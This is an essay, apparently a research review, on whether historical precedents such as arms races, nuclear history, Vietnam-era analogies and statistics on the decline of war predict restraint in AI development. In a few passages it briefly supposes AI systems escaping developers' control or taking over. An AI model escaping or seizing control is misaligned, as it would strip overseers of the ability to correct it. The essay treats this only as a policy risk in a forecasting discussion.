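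Suppose each side scores 3 if both hold back, 4 for racing alone, 1 for holding back alone and −10 if both race. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back scores 1 + 2*p* on average and racing scores 14*p* − 10. These are equal when *p* is 11/12. If both sides hold back with that probability, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, and both race in one round out of 144, or about 0.7% of the time. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance that both race at least once is about 50%. The scores are invented, and if one side always held back, this would never happen. Still, the example shows how sensible players could keep running a small risk indefinitely.

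The comparison with AI is imperfect. In Schelling's account the danger is a bargaining tool, so a government has a reason to reduce it once the dispute is over. A company that cuts safety work to get ahead doesn't want the danger to frighten anyone, and it may not believe the danger exists. Kluth adds that people are the only players in all these metaphors, which may stop being true if AI systems begin to act for themselves.

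### Rules that come after the disaster

In Chatham House's account, Chernobyl and the banking crisis finally made new rules possible. If governments usually need visible harm before they regulate, they will act too late for any danger whose first disaster kills everyone or can't be reversed. Misuse of AI might well cause smaller disasters first, but pessimists most fear losing control of a superintelligent system, because there may be nobody left in a position to learn from it.

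Bostrom imagines a world in which bombs that can destroy cities are easy to make. He thinks that after a few great cities were ruined, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such visible harm, he says, the will to take strong preventive action may never appear. Even willing governments need time to explain an arrangement, negotiate it and set up institutions, and they could have little time between the first clear warning and the last chance to act.

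If survivable disasters happen nine times as often as fatal ones, the first disaster has a 10% chance of being fatal. If fatal disasters have a 1% chance of happening each year, and governments take ten years after a survivable first disaster to remove the danger, the total chance of a fatal one rises to about 19%. Faster negotiation would reduce the risk during those ten years but not the initial 10%.

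The historical premise has exceptions. Before the first nuclear test, scientists checked whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and Grace's example of human genetic modification suggests that countries can hold back without a catastrophe. Near misses can also frighten governments into acting, as the Cuban missile crisis did. The Cold War gives pessimists a stronger point, however. Bostrom notes that both superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet achieved only limited disarmament. This suggests that even a danger everybody recognises may not be enough to produce an adequate response. The AI incidents of 2026 were warnings that people survived, so the response to them is a partial test of whether warnings lead to action.

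### The facts at issue

The mismatch argument requires evidence that evolved dispositions make leaders reckless with powerful technology, or that institutions adapt too slowly regardless of how leaders feel. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds only if a devastating technology is within reach, people will find it if research continues, and ordinary policing and diplomacy could not contain it. A record of past inventions cannot establish that such a technology is within reach.

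Compounding makes catastrophe nearly certain only if the annual risk stays constant or falls too slowly. Evidence that the risk fell after particular reforms would weaken the argument, provided the fall continued and new technologies did not add new risks. The disaster-first argument depends on how often governments have acted on a warning alone, how long they took, and whether the first serious AI disaster would leave them able to act.

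## The case that the record is a weak guide either way

Some people doubt that history can help predict what people will do about AI. Optimists and pessimists both expect it to, though they disagree about what it shows. Skeptics may accept that homicide fell and that Chernobyl led to new safety conventions, but deny that either fact helps much in predicting the response to AI. Their objections apply equally to hopeful and gloomy precedents, so it's a bad sign when somebody raises them only against the other side's examples.

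### Which past cases count

Hatz mentions several comparisons for AI, including fire, first contact with aliens, climate change, the human brain and nuclear fission. A forecaster who wants a base rate has to choose among such comparisons, and the choice can largely determine the forecast, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

| AI as | Past cases | What they suggest about restraint |
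|---|---|---|
| A weapon | Nuclear, chemical and biological arms | States limit some kinds, often after building them |
| A general-purpose technology (one with uses throughout the economy) | Steam power, electricity | Hardly anyone gives it up, and governments regulate particular uses |
| An environmental hazard | Ozone-destroying chemicals, greenhouse gases | States may agree, more easily when substitutes are cheap |
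| A more capable competitor | Early humans among other large animals | The newcomer's behaviour matters more than any agreement among the others |

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of binding limits is 30% for a weapon, 50% for an environmental hazard, and 5% for each of the other two classes. A forecaster who puts 70% of the weight on environmental hazards and splits the rest evenly gets 39%. One who puts 70% on general-purpose technologies gets 12%. They could agree about every past case and still differ by about a factor of three because they classify AI differently.

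A forecaster can partly get around this by trying several reference classes and reporting the range of estimates. If every plausible class gave roughly the same answer, the choice wouldn't matter. Here the estimates range from 5% to 50%, so reporting them discloses the uncertainty but doesn't help much with prediction.

### The outside view

A well-known argument for relying on reference classes comes from psychology. In 1976 Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school course on judgement and decision-making. He asked everyone to write down how long the team would need, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. The expert replied that about 40% had given up and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

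Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, call the original guesses an inside view because they came from thinking about the team's own plans. The expert's figures were an outside view because they relied instead on the statistics of similar cases. Kahneman later conceded in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's survey was informal, but it still predicted the delay far better than anyone's plan did. LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* describes an experiment with a similar result. Students who pictured exactly where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before.

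The economist Robin Hanson thinks this lesson extends to AI. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he bases his forecast on four past transitions to faster growth, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He thinks early adopters gained a smaller advantage each time, partly because others got better at learning from them. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson therefore expects only moderate inequality from the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". If he is right, winning an AI race would give a smaller advantage than many people fear, and restraint should be easier to sustain.

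Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, calls disputes over which past cases to use as a comparison "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* he compares three ways to classify the singularity, a point at which AI would transform the pace of change. A commenter had grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true, so nothing much should happen. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry, so growth should speed up across the whole economy. Yudkowsky says that if he had to play, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look absurdly cautious. Governments would have nothing to negotiate if the first comparison is right, and perhaps very little time to negotiate if the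 last one is.

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view, or predicting from similar past cases, for homework and shopping. A student's next assignment is about as similar to past ones as they are to each other, and much the same forces cause each delay, so past delays help predict the next. He doesn't think farming and AI are alike in this way, and would rather reason about causes and accept that his predictions will be weak and vague.

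Hanson replied under the post that his case had never rested on that one projection. He thought the important question was how well grounded an argument's concepts are. He said that "intelligence" and "self-improving" are abstractions too, and he wanted to know how reliable they had been when other people reasoned with them.

According to *The Outside View isn't magic*, people's plans are systematically too optimistic, and experience rarely cures this. A reference class of past cases helps planners because their error has a known direction. It is much less clear whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance that rivals will hold back, so nobody can assume that a base rate would correct their forecasts.

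Part of the trouble is that people use the phrase "outside view" to mean different things. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists the meanings he remembers from hundreds of conversations, which include using reference classes, extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias, and feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and he thinks the others benefit undeservedly from its good reputation. He thinks a reference class should contain a fairly large number of closely similar cases, and that anything looser is an analogy. By that standard, nearly every historical argument about cooperation on AI is an analogy. One reviewer of the post thought that banning the phrase went too far, since it still marks a useful distinction, and that asking people what they mean by it would be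 enough.

### One nuclear age

Many of the precedents in this debate are nuclear, and there has been only one nuclear age. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early proposals for international control of the bomb, raise this as the "n=1" problem. Counting individual crises or treaties gives a larger sample, but these cases are not independent. Washington and Moscow took part in many of them, leaders remembered earlier ones, and a nuclear war in 1962 would have prevented most of the later ones.

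Statisticians have a rough way to adjust for this. If *n* episodes all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they contain about as much information about an average as this many independent episodes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a historian counts 20 dangerous episodes that ended without catastrophe. If the correlation between their outcomes, ρ, is 0.2, they provide about as much evidence as four independent episodes. If ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much as two. At the conventional 95% level, 20 independent episodes without catastrophe would rule out a chance of catastrophe above about 14% per episode. Four would rule out only a chance above about 53%, and two a chance above about 78%. Nobody can measure ρ well from a single run of history, so choosing among these figures is largely guesswork. The count may also be biased because a catastrophe could have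 left nobody to do the counting, a problem known as the anthropic shadow.

Historians also can't rerun the period with one thing changed. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to get his colleagues to keep their fission research secret. Hatz describes three very different assessments of secrecy in those years. Katja Grace thinks Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best, though they probably contributed to later censorship. Toby Ord stresses that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and he expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak too. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can do harm by damaging deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. Anyone judging how much secrecy achieved would need to know when other countries would have built a bomb without it, and no archive contains that information.

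A single case can still be worth studying closely. Memos and minutes often show why a government made a decision, and this is evidence about causes even if the decision was made only once. Researchers can also add cases from aviation, biotechnology or finance, as several works in Hatz's review do, but this makes the cases in the sample less alike.

### The chicken's evidence

More cases would not help if the conditions that produced them have changed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the example of a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then one day wrings its neck. Suppose the chicken starts out thinking that every possible probability of being fed is equally likely, and learns from each morning. After *n* feedings and no disappointments, it should put the chance of another feeding at

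$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

A chicken that has survived 100 mornings on a farm might use that record to put its chance of surviving the next one at 99%. Its arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that the conditions behind the record will stay the same. Its confidence grows each morning and is highest on the day it is killed. If the farmer was fattening it up, the feeding it took as evidence of safety was part of the process that killed it. Similarly, an AI company might share its safety research for years while it has little to lose by doing so, then stop once a rival gets close. Its long record of openness would be poor evidence of how it behaves under pressure.

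A long record does not by itself justify assuming that a pattern will continue. Bertrand Russell's chicken was fed every day until the farmer killed it. To predict what would happen, it needed to know why the farmer fed it and whether that reason would last. Anyone who predicts restraint on AI needs to know the same about past restraint. The record would also be a better guide if it included periods as unsettled as the one to come, since a pattern that survived earlier upheavals is more likely to survive the next one. *The critical role of history in scenario thinking* (Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright, 2016) recommends using history to analyse causes in this way, without relying on it so heavily that one overlooks how the future may differ.

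The chicken could also have chosen a better reference class. If it had counted farm chickens instead of mornings, it would have found that most of them are eaten. Hanson does something similar when he counts changes in the growth rate instead of years of growth, because his class consists of the moments when the old conditions ended. But this leaves him with very few cases. Yudkowsky quotes figures from him in which the doubling time shrank by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 60 as humans, farming and industry arrived. Dividing the present doubling time of 15 years by each of those gives anything from three weeks to three months, while Hanson's own estimate is a week to a month.

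Hanson also fairly warns anyone who invokes the chicken that people always find reasons why their own case is exceptional. Many said, for example, that the old rules no longer applied to dotcom companies. Anyone who claims that AI has changed the conditions ought to name the condition that changed and explain how the outcome depended on it.

### How leaders choose their precedents

All of this assumes that forecasters are trying to get the right answer. But people often choose a precedent because it is the first one they think of, or because it supports what they already want to do. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) examines how American officials used history when they decided to fight in Vietnam.

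On 21 July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers discussed whether to commit 100,000 troops. George Ball argued against it, and several colleagues attacked his case. Then Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, said that staying out carried a greater risk of a third world war. "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" he asked, referring to the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. As Khong sets out the inference, Western indolence at Munich led to a world war, the West was being indolent about Vietnam, and so Vietnam would lead to a world war too.

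Khong concludes that officials used analogies to think as well as to persuade, which is evidence against the objection that Lodge had already made up his mind and used Munich to sell the policy. Khong interviewed senior officials, including Ball, McGeorge Bundy and Dean Rusk, and read recently declassified documents. He separately counted the analogies that officials used in public and in private between 1950 and 1966, since an analogy used only to sell a policy should appear much less often in private. He also compared the lessons that officials drew from each analogy with the option they chose. He concludes that three analogies, Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, can account for America's choices.

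*Analogies at War* examines how US officials used history when deciding whether to fight in Vietnam. They took Korea as a case for gradual escalation and Munich as a case against appeasement, and these two overshadowed the warning from the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. They relied on surface similarities and tended to ignore evidence that didn't fit. The match between their lessons and their choices doesn't prove that the lessons shaped the choices, since officials who already favoured force may also have preferred the Munich analogy. Officials also used the analogies in private, which reduces that worry but doesn't remove it, because people try to persuade their colleagues in private too.

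Khong's other examples are not very encouraging. British and French leaders who thought that rigid diplomacy had caused the First World War were conciliatory towards Germany in the 1930s. Leaders who blamed that conciliation for the next war then saw a new Hitler in Korea in 1950 and at Suez in 1956. Woodrow Wilson feared war with Britain partly because he and James Madison, who was president during the War of 1812, were the only Princeton men to have reached the White House. Khong's happier case is the Cuban missile crisis. John F. Kennedy worried about repeating 1914 and about carrying out a Pearl Harbor in reverse, and these worries helped persuade him to blockade Cuba instead of bombing it.

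People who agree on which precedent matters can still draw different lessons from it. In *Parallels, prescience and the past*, Mumford (2015) describes how Vietnam preoccupied the Bush administration after the attacks of September 2001. George W. Bush feared losing the public's trust, Colin Powell worried that there was no coherent strategy, and Donald Rumsfeld objected to pauses in the bombing because they reminded him of Vietnam. Mumford thinks that since 2001 politicians have increasingly chosen analogies to justify policies on ideological grounds.

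Hindsight makes selection worse, because an outcome tends to look inevitable once it has happened. Zaidi and Dafoe, in Hatz's account, describe the first years after the war as a rare moment when influential people seriously considered giving up the American monopoly on the bomb, yet the Baruch Plan now looks doomed from the start. A pessimist who remembers only that the plan failed will overestimate how predictable the failure was, and an optimist can make the same mistake about a treaty that held.

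Neustadt and May (1986), in *Thinking in Time*, offer a practical way to check historical analogies. According to *A Framework for Foresight* in War on the Rocks, decision-makers first list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone proposes an analogy, they list the likenesses and differences, and May wanted at least three of each. NASA has published a checklist with similar steps.

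If Johnson's advisers had done this with Lodge's remark, the likenesses might have included an aggressive government, a weaker neighbour and distant democracies reluctant to fight. Among the differences, North Vietnam was not a great power like Nazi Germany, the war in South Vietnam was partly a civil war, and China might have joined in if the United States went too far. The presumptions would have included that a victory for Hanoi would lead to a world war, which is what the analogy was supposed to show.

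An exercise like this slows people down, which is much of its purpose. It does not tell them which differences matter, and somebody with a favourite precedent can easily write a list that favours it. *Analogies at War* concludes that people can't do without analogies, but that deep biases limit how much better they can get at using them.

### Without precedents

Judging AI purely on its own terms would mean ignoring precedents, and judgement without precedents has a poor record too. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) quotes a review by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which reports that entrepreneurs are often far more optimistic about their chances than base rates warrant. It also quotes Kahneman and Lovallo's claim that, with equal intelligence and skill, the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate. *The outside view* mentions that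 planners used this approach for Edinburgh's trams and London's Crossrail. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association recommends adding reference classes to traditional methods for non-routine projects.

Hanson argues that even a crude outside view is typically much better than intuition, just as simple linear models often beat experts even though the world isn't linear. A participant in the same mailing-list discussion objected that Kahneman's example worked because the reference class was obvious. The objection is good because building projects and school courses have many predecessors and a clear finish. The outside view's success in those cases doesn't show that a base rate from a handful of arms races would beat an expert on AI.

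However, the expert's intuition probably owes a lot to half-remembered cases that nobody has checked. Other people can at least criticise an explicit list of precedents. A weak base rate can also be a starting point, as long as the forecaster is willing to move away from it. In the earlier example, states restrained 6 of 20 dangerous technologies. If a forecaster gives that record the full weight of 20 cases, one new and closely relevant instance of restraint raises the estimate from 30% to 33%. If the forecaster gives it the weight of only four cases, the same instance raises the estimate to 44%, and an instance of failure lowers it to 24%.

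Hatz's review mainly finds that history can also be useful without producing a forecast. She selected 43 works after searching two citation databases, a preprint server and the web, and argues that they use nuclear history for several purposes that don't require the two technologies being compared to be closely similar.

History can supply concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction to AI, proposing that the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would deter any state from trying to dominate through superintelligence. Stafford and colleagues combine features of nuclear arms races and patent races, and find that investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. History also supplies warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's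 lead. Finally, history supplies policy ideas. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, and Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea of international control for emerging technologies. Hatz adds that it is also useful to learn when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI because the two technologies differ.

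Hatz's argument is convincing for concepts and policy ideas, which people can borrow from almost anywhere and test on their merits. But a warning depends on the two situations being alike. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason not to lock in a lead only if today's rivals would object as Moscow did. Hatz allows that these uses benefit from "some minimal commonality". Her sample also leans towards writers who found nuclear history useful, because she left out works that made no recommendations or didn't engage enough with a nuclear case. She notes that early studies often concentrated on the 1940s, while more recent ones frequently look at later treaties and regulators. She suggests that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

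## Whether war has declined

The statistical dispute over Pinker's argument is mostly about the long peace, the period since 1945 without a direct major war between great powers. Both sides accept that it happened, but they disagree about whether something made war less likely or the world has just been lucky. If it was luck, the long peace needs no explanation and gives no reason to expect restraint over AI. Most of the research covers the past 200 years, so it has little bearing on prehistoric violence.

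### What to count

Researchers can measure war by the number of wars, the number of people killed in them, or the share of the population killed. These measures can move in opposite directions. In the invented example below, the world has 1.5 billion people and 50 countries in one half-century, and 6 billion people and 190 countries in a later one.

| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
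| Wars | 20 | 25 | up 25% |
| Battle deaths | 1.5 million | 3 million | up 100% |
| Battle deaths per 100,000 people | 100 | 50 | down 50% |
| Wars per 1,000 pairs of countries | 16.3 | 1.4 | down 91% |

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset objects to both kinds of division in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He says that dividing deaths by world population amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of countries assumes that every pair is equally likely to fight. Population and the number of countries have both grown so much that either division tends to show a decline, even if wars are as frequent and deadly as ever.

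In a 2018 post for the University of Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort defends dividing war deaths by world population, arguing that losing a million people is worse for a world of one billion than for a world of ten billion. That is a good reason to use the death rate to estimate how likely an ordinary person is to die in battle. The rate is a worse measure of whether governments have learned to hold back, because births in peaceful countries lower it even if no government restrains itself.

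The death counts are also unreliable. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, give the Taiping rebellion in 19th-century China as an extreme case. The usual estimate is about 20 million deaths, but the Correlates of War project, whose data most of these researchers use, lists about 111,000 battle deaths, and only for the later phase of the war. Researchers also have to decide whether the Second World War was one war or several. Even an accurate count could mislead because, as van Weezel (2020) mentions in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, better military medicine may reduce battle deaths without reducing the fighting.

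### Why a quiet period can be luck

War deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large events account for much of the total. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed such a distribution, with the average still at about 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone meeting them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that tall people had died out, until a giant appeared and raised the average height seen so far.

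Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist and pacifist who drove an ambulance in the First World War, proposed a formula for this pattern in the sizes of wars. In its modern form, the chance that a war above some minimum size $x_{\min}$ kills at least $x$ people in battle is

$$\Pr(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha - 1)}.$$

A lower exponent α makes very large wars more common. Clauset estimates it at about 1.53 for interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At that value, about 30% of the wars that reach any given size also reach ten times that size. For any exponent below 2, the formula's average is infinite, so the average of past wars does not converge on a stable value as more wars are counted. The world's population limits how many people a real war can kill, but that limit is too high to stabilize the average much. By van Weezel's figures, fewer than 9% of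 the 570 wars from 1816 to 2007 were deadlier than the average, because a few enormous wars raised it.

The formula also suggests that the largest past war is a poor guide to the largest possible one. Clauset's data contain 95 wars. If nothing has changed, the next war has about a 1% chance of being deadlier than any of them. If it is, there is a 30% chance that it will be at least ten times as deadly as the Second World War.

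### Clauset's test

Clauset tested whether a stationary process, one whose probabilities stay the same, could have produced the modern record of war. He used the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Both the gaps between wars and the sizes of the 51 largest were compatible with a stationary process.

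He called a war "large" if it was in the deadliest quarter, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Ten of them began between 1914 and 1939. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He dated wars by when they began, so the Second World War falls in the earlier period.

To find out how surprising the later quiet was, he simulated alternative histories:

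1. He kept the real starting dates of all 95 wars.
2. For each date, he drew a size at random from the 95 real sizes and put it back before the next draw. The Second World War's 16.6 million battle deaths could therefore land in 1850, come up twice, or not come up at all.
3. He counted the large wars as the years passed.
4. He repeated this many times, and worked out how often a history contained a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

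In these histories, a war in 1830 and a war in 1990 have the same chance of being large, so any quiet period in them is luck. About 62% of the histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one. Even the violence of 1914–1939 was not very unusual, since about 11% of the histories had at least ten large wars within 27 years.

Clauset then extended the simulated histories beyond 2003, with new wars starting at the historical rate, and assumed that real large wars would keep arriving every 12.8 years. It would take about another century for the long peace to become statistically significant, meaning that 95% of the simulated histories had more large wars than the real one. His earlier article, *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), gives a range of 100 to 140 years. If there were no more large wars, the date would come only a few decades sooner.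 In an interview with Nautilus, he said that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten that time somewhat.

### What the test could miss

The 62% is the chance that such a quiet period would occur somewhere in 181 years if nothing had changed, not the probability that war has stayed the same. The chance that the years after 1939 in particular would be so quiet is lower. If large wars had kept starting independently at the rate of 1823–1939, about ten would have begun in the next 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer would have been about 6%.

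That is close to the usual 5% threshold for significance, which makes the long peace look much less like luck. Whether it is the better figure depends on whether people had reason to expect a change around then, before they saw the later data. Optimists can cite nuclear weapons and the United Nations as reasons. Sceptics can answer that people single out this period because it was quiet, and that almost any period would look peaceful after one that included the start of both world wars.

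Failing to detect a change also doesn't show that none occurred. If the rate of large wars had halved after 1939, a test at the 5% level with only 64 years of data would miss the change about 59% of the time, even if the earlier rate were known exactly. Clauset's simulations may be even less sensitive to a change, because they draw war sizes from the whole period, including the long peace.

Clauset cannot rule out a change, but he thinks it cannot have been dramatic. He concludes that efforts to prevent large wars have not yet changed the figures enough for anyone to tell whether they are working. Even a halving of large wars, which would be a remarkable achievement for diplomacy, could easily go unnoticed.

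He also cannot explain why war has apparently not changed since 1823, when population, trade, technology and the number of states have all changed enormously. One possibility is that a fall in one region offset a rise in others. European powers stopped fighting each other after 1945, while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Another is that the things that promote peace can provoke a reaction. Trade may make war less attractive, for instance, but globalisation may also feed nationalism. In either case, some efforts to prevent war could have succeeded even though the total amount of war stayed about the same.

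### Waiting times and the burden of proof

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb reached a similar conclusion in 2016 from a much longer record, from the year 60 to 2015. They studied the sizes of conflicts and the gaps between very deadly ones. According to a summary by Fagan and colleagues, Cirillo and Taleb found no evidence that either had changed. Seventy years without one of the deadliest wars is not a long time if such wars are usually generations apart.

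In Clauset's model, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century. At that rate, the chance of going 80 years without one is about 64%. If the risk had halved after 1945, that chance would be about 80%. The absence of a third world war is therefore some evidence that the risk has fallen, but it is only about 1.25 times as likely under a halved risk as under an unchanged one.

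Taleb criticizes Pinker by name in the glossary of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), under the heading "Pseudo-empiricism or Pinker Problem". Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat replied to Cirillo and Taleb. They argued that concluding that war stayed the same after 1945 requires directly comparing the periods before and after, and they listed several qualitative changes that suggested a more peaceful world. Spagat and van Weezel later made such a comparison and rejected the hypothesis of no change for some definitions of a large war but not for others.

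Much of this dispute is about which side has to prove its case. Cirillo, Taleb and Clauset assume that the process producing wars has stayed constant unless strong evidence shows otherwise, which is a sensible precaution against seeing trends in noise. But a forecaster has to estimate the risk even when the evidence is weak, and the usual threshold for significance doesn't help with that. After reading Clauset, someone who already had good reasons to think that trade and international organisations prevent wars could reasonably still think so, but someone whose only reason was the relative peace since 1945 should be much less confident.

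The political scientist Bear Braumoeller sided with the sceptics in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to a *Hemoclysm Working Paper* from Royal Holloway, he and Clauset each fitted one power law to wars up to the Second World War and another to the wars after it. Neither could rule out that the two had the same slope, which would mean that wars were still as prone to become enormous. Both took this failure to find a difference as a sign of continuity. But few large wars have occurred since 1945, so the later slope is hard to estimate, and both could have missed a moderate change.

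### Studies that find a break

Other researchers look for a change-point, a date that divides the record into two parts with different probabilities. They ask whether two processes describe the record better than one, while Clauset asks whether one constant process could have produced it, and the answer to both questions can be yes.

Hjort tried this on Clauset's 95 wars. Among the 51 largest, he found the clearest break at 7 February 1965, when the Vietnam War was escalating. The exponent was about 1.45 before that date and 1.93 after it. By the earlier formula, the share of wars of any given size that go on to reach ten times that size fell from about 35% to about 12%. Hjort reports a p-value of 0.007, meaning a difference this large would be very unlikely if nothing had changed.

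That figure probably exaggerates the evidence. Hjort chose 1965 because the difference was greatest there, and a search over many dates will often find one that looks significant. His checks that did not fix a date in advance were less impressive. One was too weak to reject the hypothesis of no change, and another, which he had tuned to detect a break of this sort, gave a p-value of 0.06. He also warns that the range of plausible dates is very wide. Still, Pinker seems to have taken the post seriously. PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* describes him as apparently having second thoughts after reading it. (PRIO is the Peace Research Institute Oslo.)

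Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) then developed a method that uses wars of every size instead of only the largest. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, they found that 1950 was the most likely change-point. In Science Norway's *The world has become more peaceful*, Nygård says that the wars after the Korean War killed a quarter as many people as the wars before it. Hjort adds that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but he and Cunen are confident that a change occurred.

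Van Weezel's 570 wars include civil wars, which Clauset left out because they have different causes and tend to be smaller. For each possible turning point, van Weezel compared the share of wars above various sizes before and after it, and estimated the probability that the share had fallen. When he divided deaths by world population, the most likely turning point was 1947, and the average probability of a decline passed 66%, his threshold for calling a decline likely. With raw deaths, the probability never rose above 37%. So the evidence for a decline in his data depends on dividing by world population, which Clauset rejects. Van Weezel points out that the raw figures don't suggest that war has got worse either, although far more people could now be killed.

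Fagan and colleagues allowed for more than one break. Because most methods detected changes where there were none, they tested the methods on artificial wars with known breaks. They then applied the two best methods to two sets of real wars and had most confidence in breaks that both methods found. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, and also in the 1830s and in 1994. The results were less consistent when they divided deaths by population. They found no change in conflicts in which no state took part, which is some reassurance that their approach does not find breaks everywhere.

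Breaks around 1910 and 1950 suggest a different account from Pinker's. The world wars may have been an exceptionally violent interruption, after which war became less deadly again. That pattern would not show a steady improvement that we could project forward. The University of York's *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020) presented the research more confidently than the paper did. Fagan and colleagues say they were not trying to prove or disprove any thesis and did not test for gradual changes of the kind Pinker describes.

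The several studies that point to the years between 1945 and 1965 rely on largely the same wars, so they are not fully independent. Even the second dataset that Fagan and colleagues used, which van Weezel also used, began as a revision of the Correlates of War. On balance, these studies make it more likely than not that wars became less deadly after the mid-20th century, especially relative to population. They are much weaker evidence about the very largest wars, because there have been so few.

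Knowing when battle deaths changed also doesn't show why they changed. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tries to get closer to a cause by combining battle deaths with how often anti-war language appears in print. Some political scientists think fewer people die in battle because of a moral and political shift, and such a shift should be visible in what people write. But the method assumes that a single underlying change affected both the deaths and the language, which the paper calls a strong assumption. The same breaks in the data would also be consistent with nuclear deterrence or with Europe being exhausted.

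### The figures for 2025

Clauset's data end in 2003. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden has more recent data and uses a much lower threshold, counting any armed conflict that involves at least one government and kills at least 25 people in battle in a year. It recorded 65 of these state-based conflicts in 2025, eight of them between states. It puts deaths that year at about 244,600.

Press accounts differ on how 2025 ranks against earlier years. A year's rank can depend on whether the ranking counts conflicts, deaths or deaths per person. The 244,600 deaths in 2025 amount to about 3 per 100,000 people, given a world population of about 8.2 billion. Battle deaths in the Second World War averaged roughly 120 per 100,000 people a year. A year can therefore be bad by recent standards and still have a far lower death rate than the worst years of the 20th century.

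The eight conflicts between states may matter more here than the total, since AI agreements would have to be between states. Science Norway reported in the eighth year of the Syrian war that conflicts between states were still becoming rarer.

None of this can simply be added to Clauset's series, which counts whole wars rather than years of fighting, but Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine would clearly qualify as a large war. Over the 22 years from 2004 to 2025, the long peace's rate would produce about 1.7 large wars and the 1823–1939 rate about 3.5. If Ukraine were the only large war in that period, the long peace would have continued in Clauset's sense. If there were two or three more, it would be hard to tell which rate applied.

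### What this implies for AI

Even a proven decline in war would be weak evidence that people will show restraint with AI. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly during the long peace, but they built huge nuclear arsenals. Anyone who expects the decline of war to predict restraint with AI needs to explain why the two countries did not show the same restraint in building those weapons. If deterrence explains the peace, the arms race may even have helped to cause it. Companies and governments that develop AI are mostly deciding whether to build something, so the arms race is a closer comparison than the avoidance of war.

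A decline in war could indirectly help countries hold back from developing dangerous technologies. In the assurance game, each side needs more trust in its rival to hold back when falling behind would be disastrous. If countries were less likely to attack weaker rivals, falling behind in AI would be less frightening, and holding back would require less trust. But leaders would have to believe that war had declined, and a government that has just watched a neighbour being invaded probably won't. Governments at peace are also more likely to accept each other's inspectors.

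Pessimists can't infer much from the lack of a clear decline in war. Governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals during the same two centuries in which Clauset finds no such decline. They can cooperate a great deal on other problems even if war stays as frequent. But the lack of a clear decline does count against the belief that humanity is becoming so much more peaceful that rivals will handle AI sensibly without much effort.

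The statistics of war also suggest that it will be hard to tell whether AI safety measures work. A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that new rules were working, just as civilisation's survival since 1945 is weak evidence that the annual risk is low. If AI accidents, like wars, are heavy-tailed, a record of small ones would reveal little about how bad the worst could be. Governments would need to judge the rules by more frequent events, for example by how many violations inspectors find and how quickly developers notice that a system has escaped their control.

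## What evolution suggests about violence and cooperation

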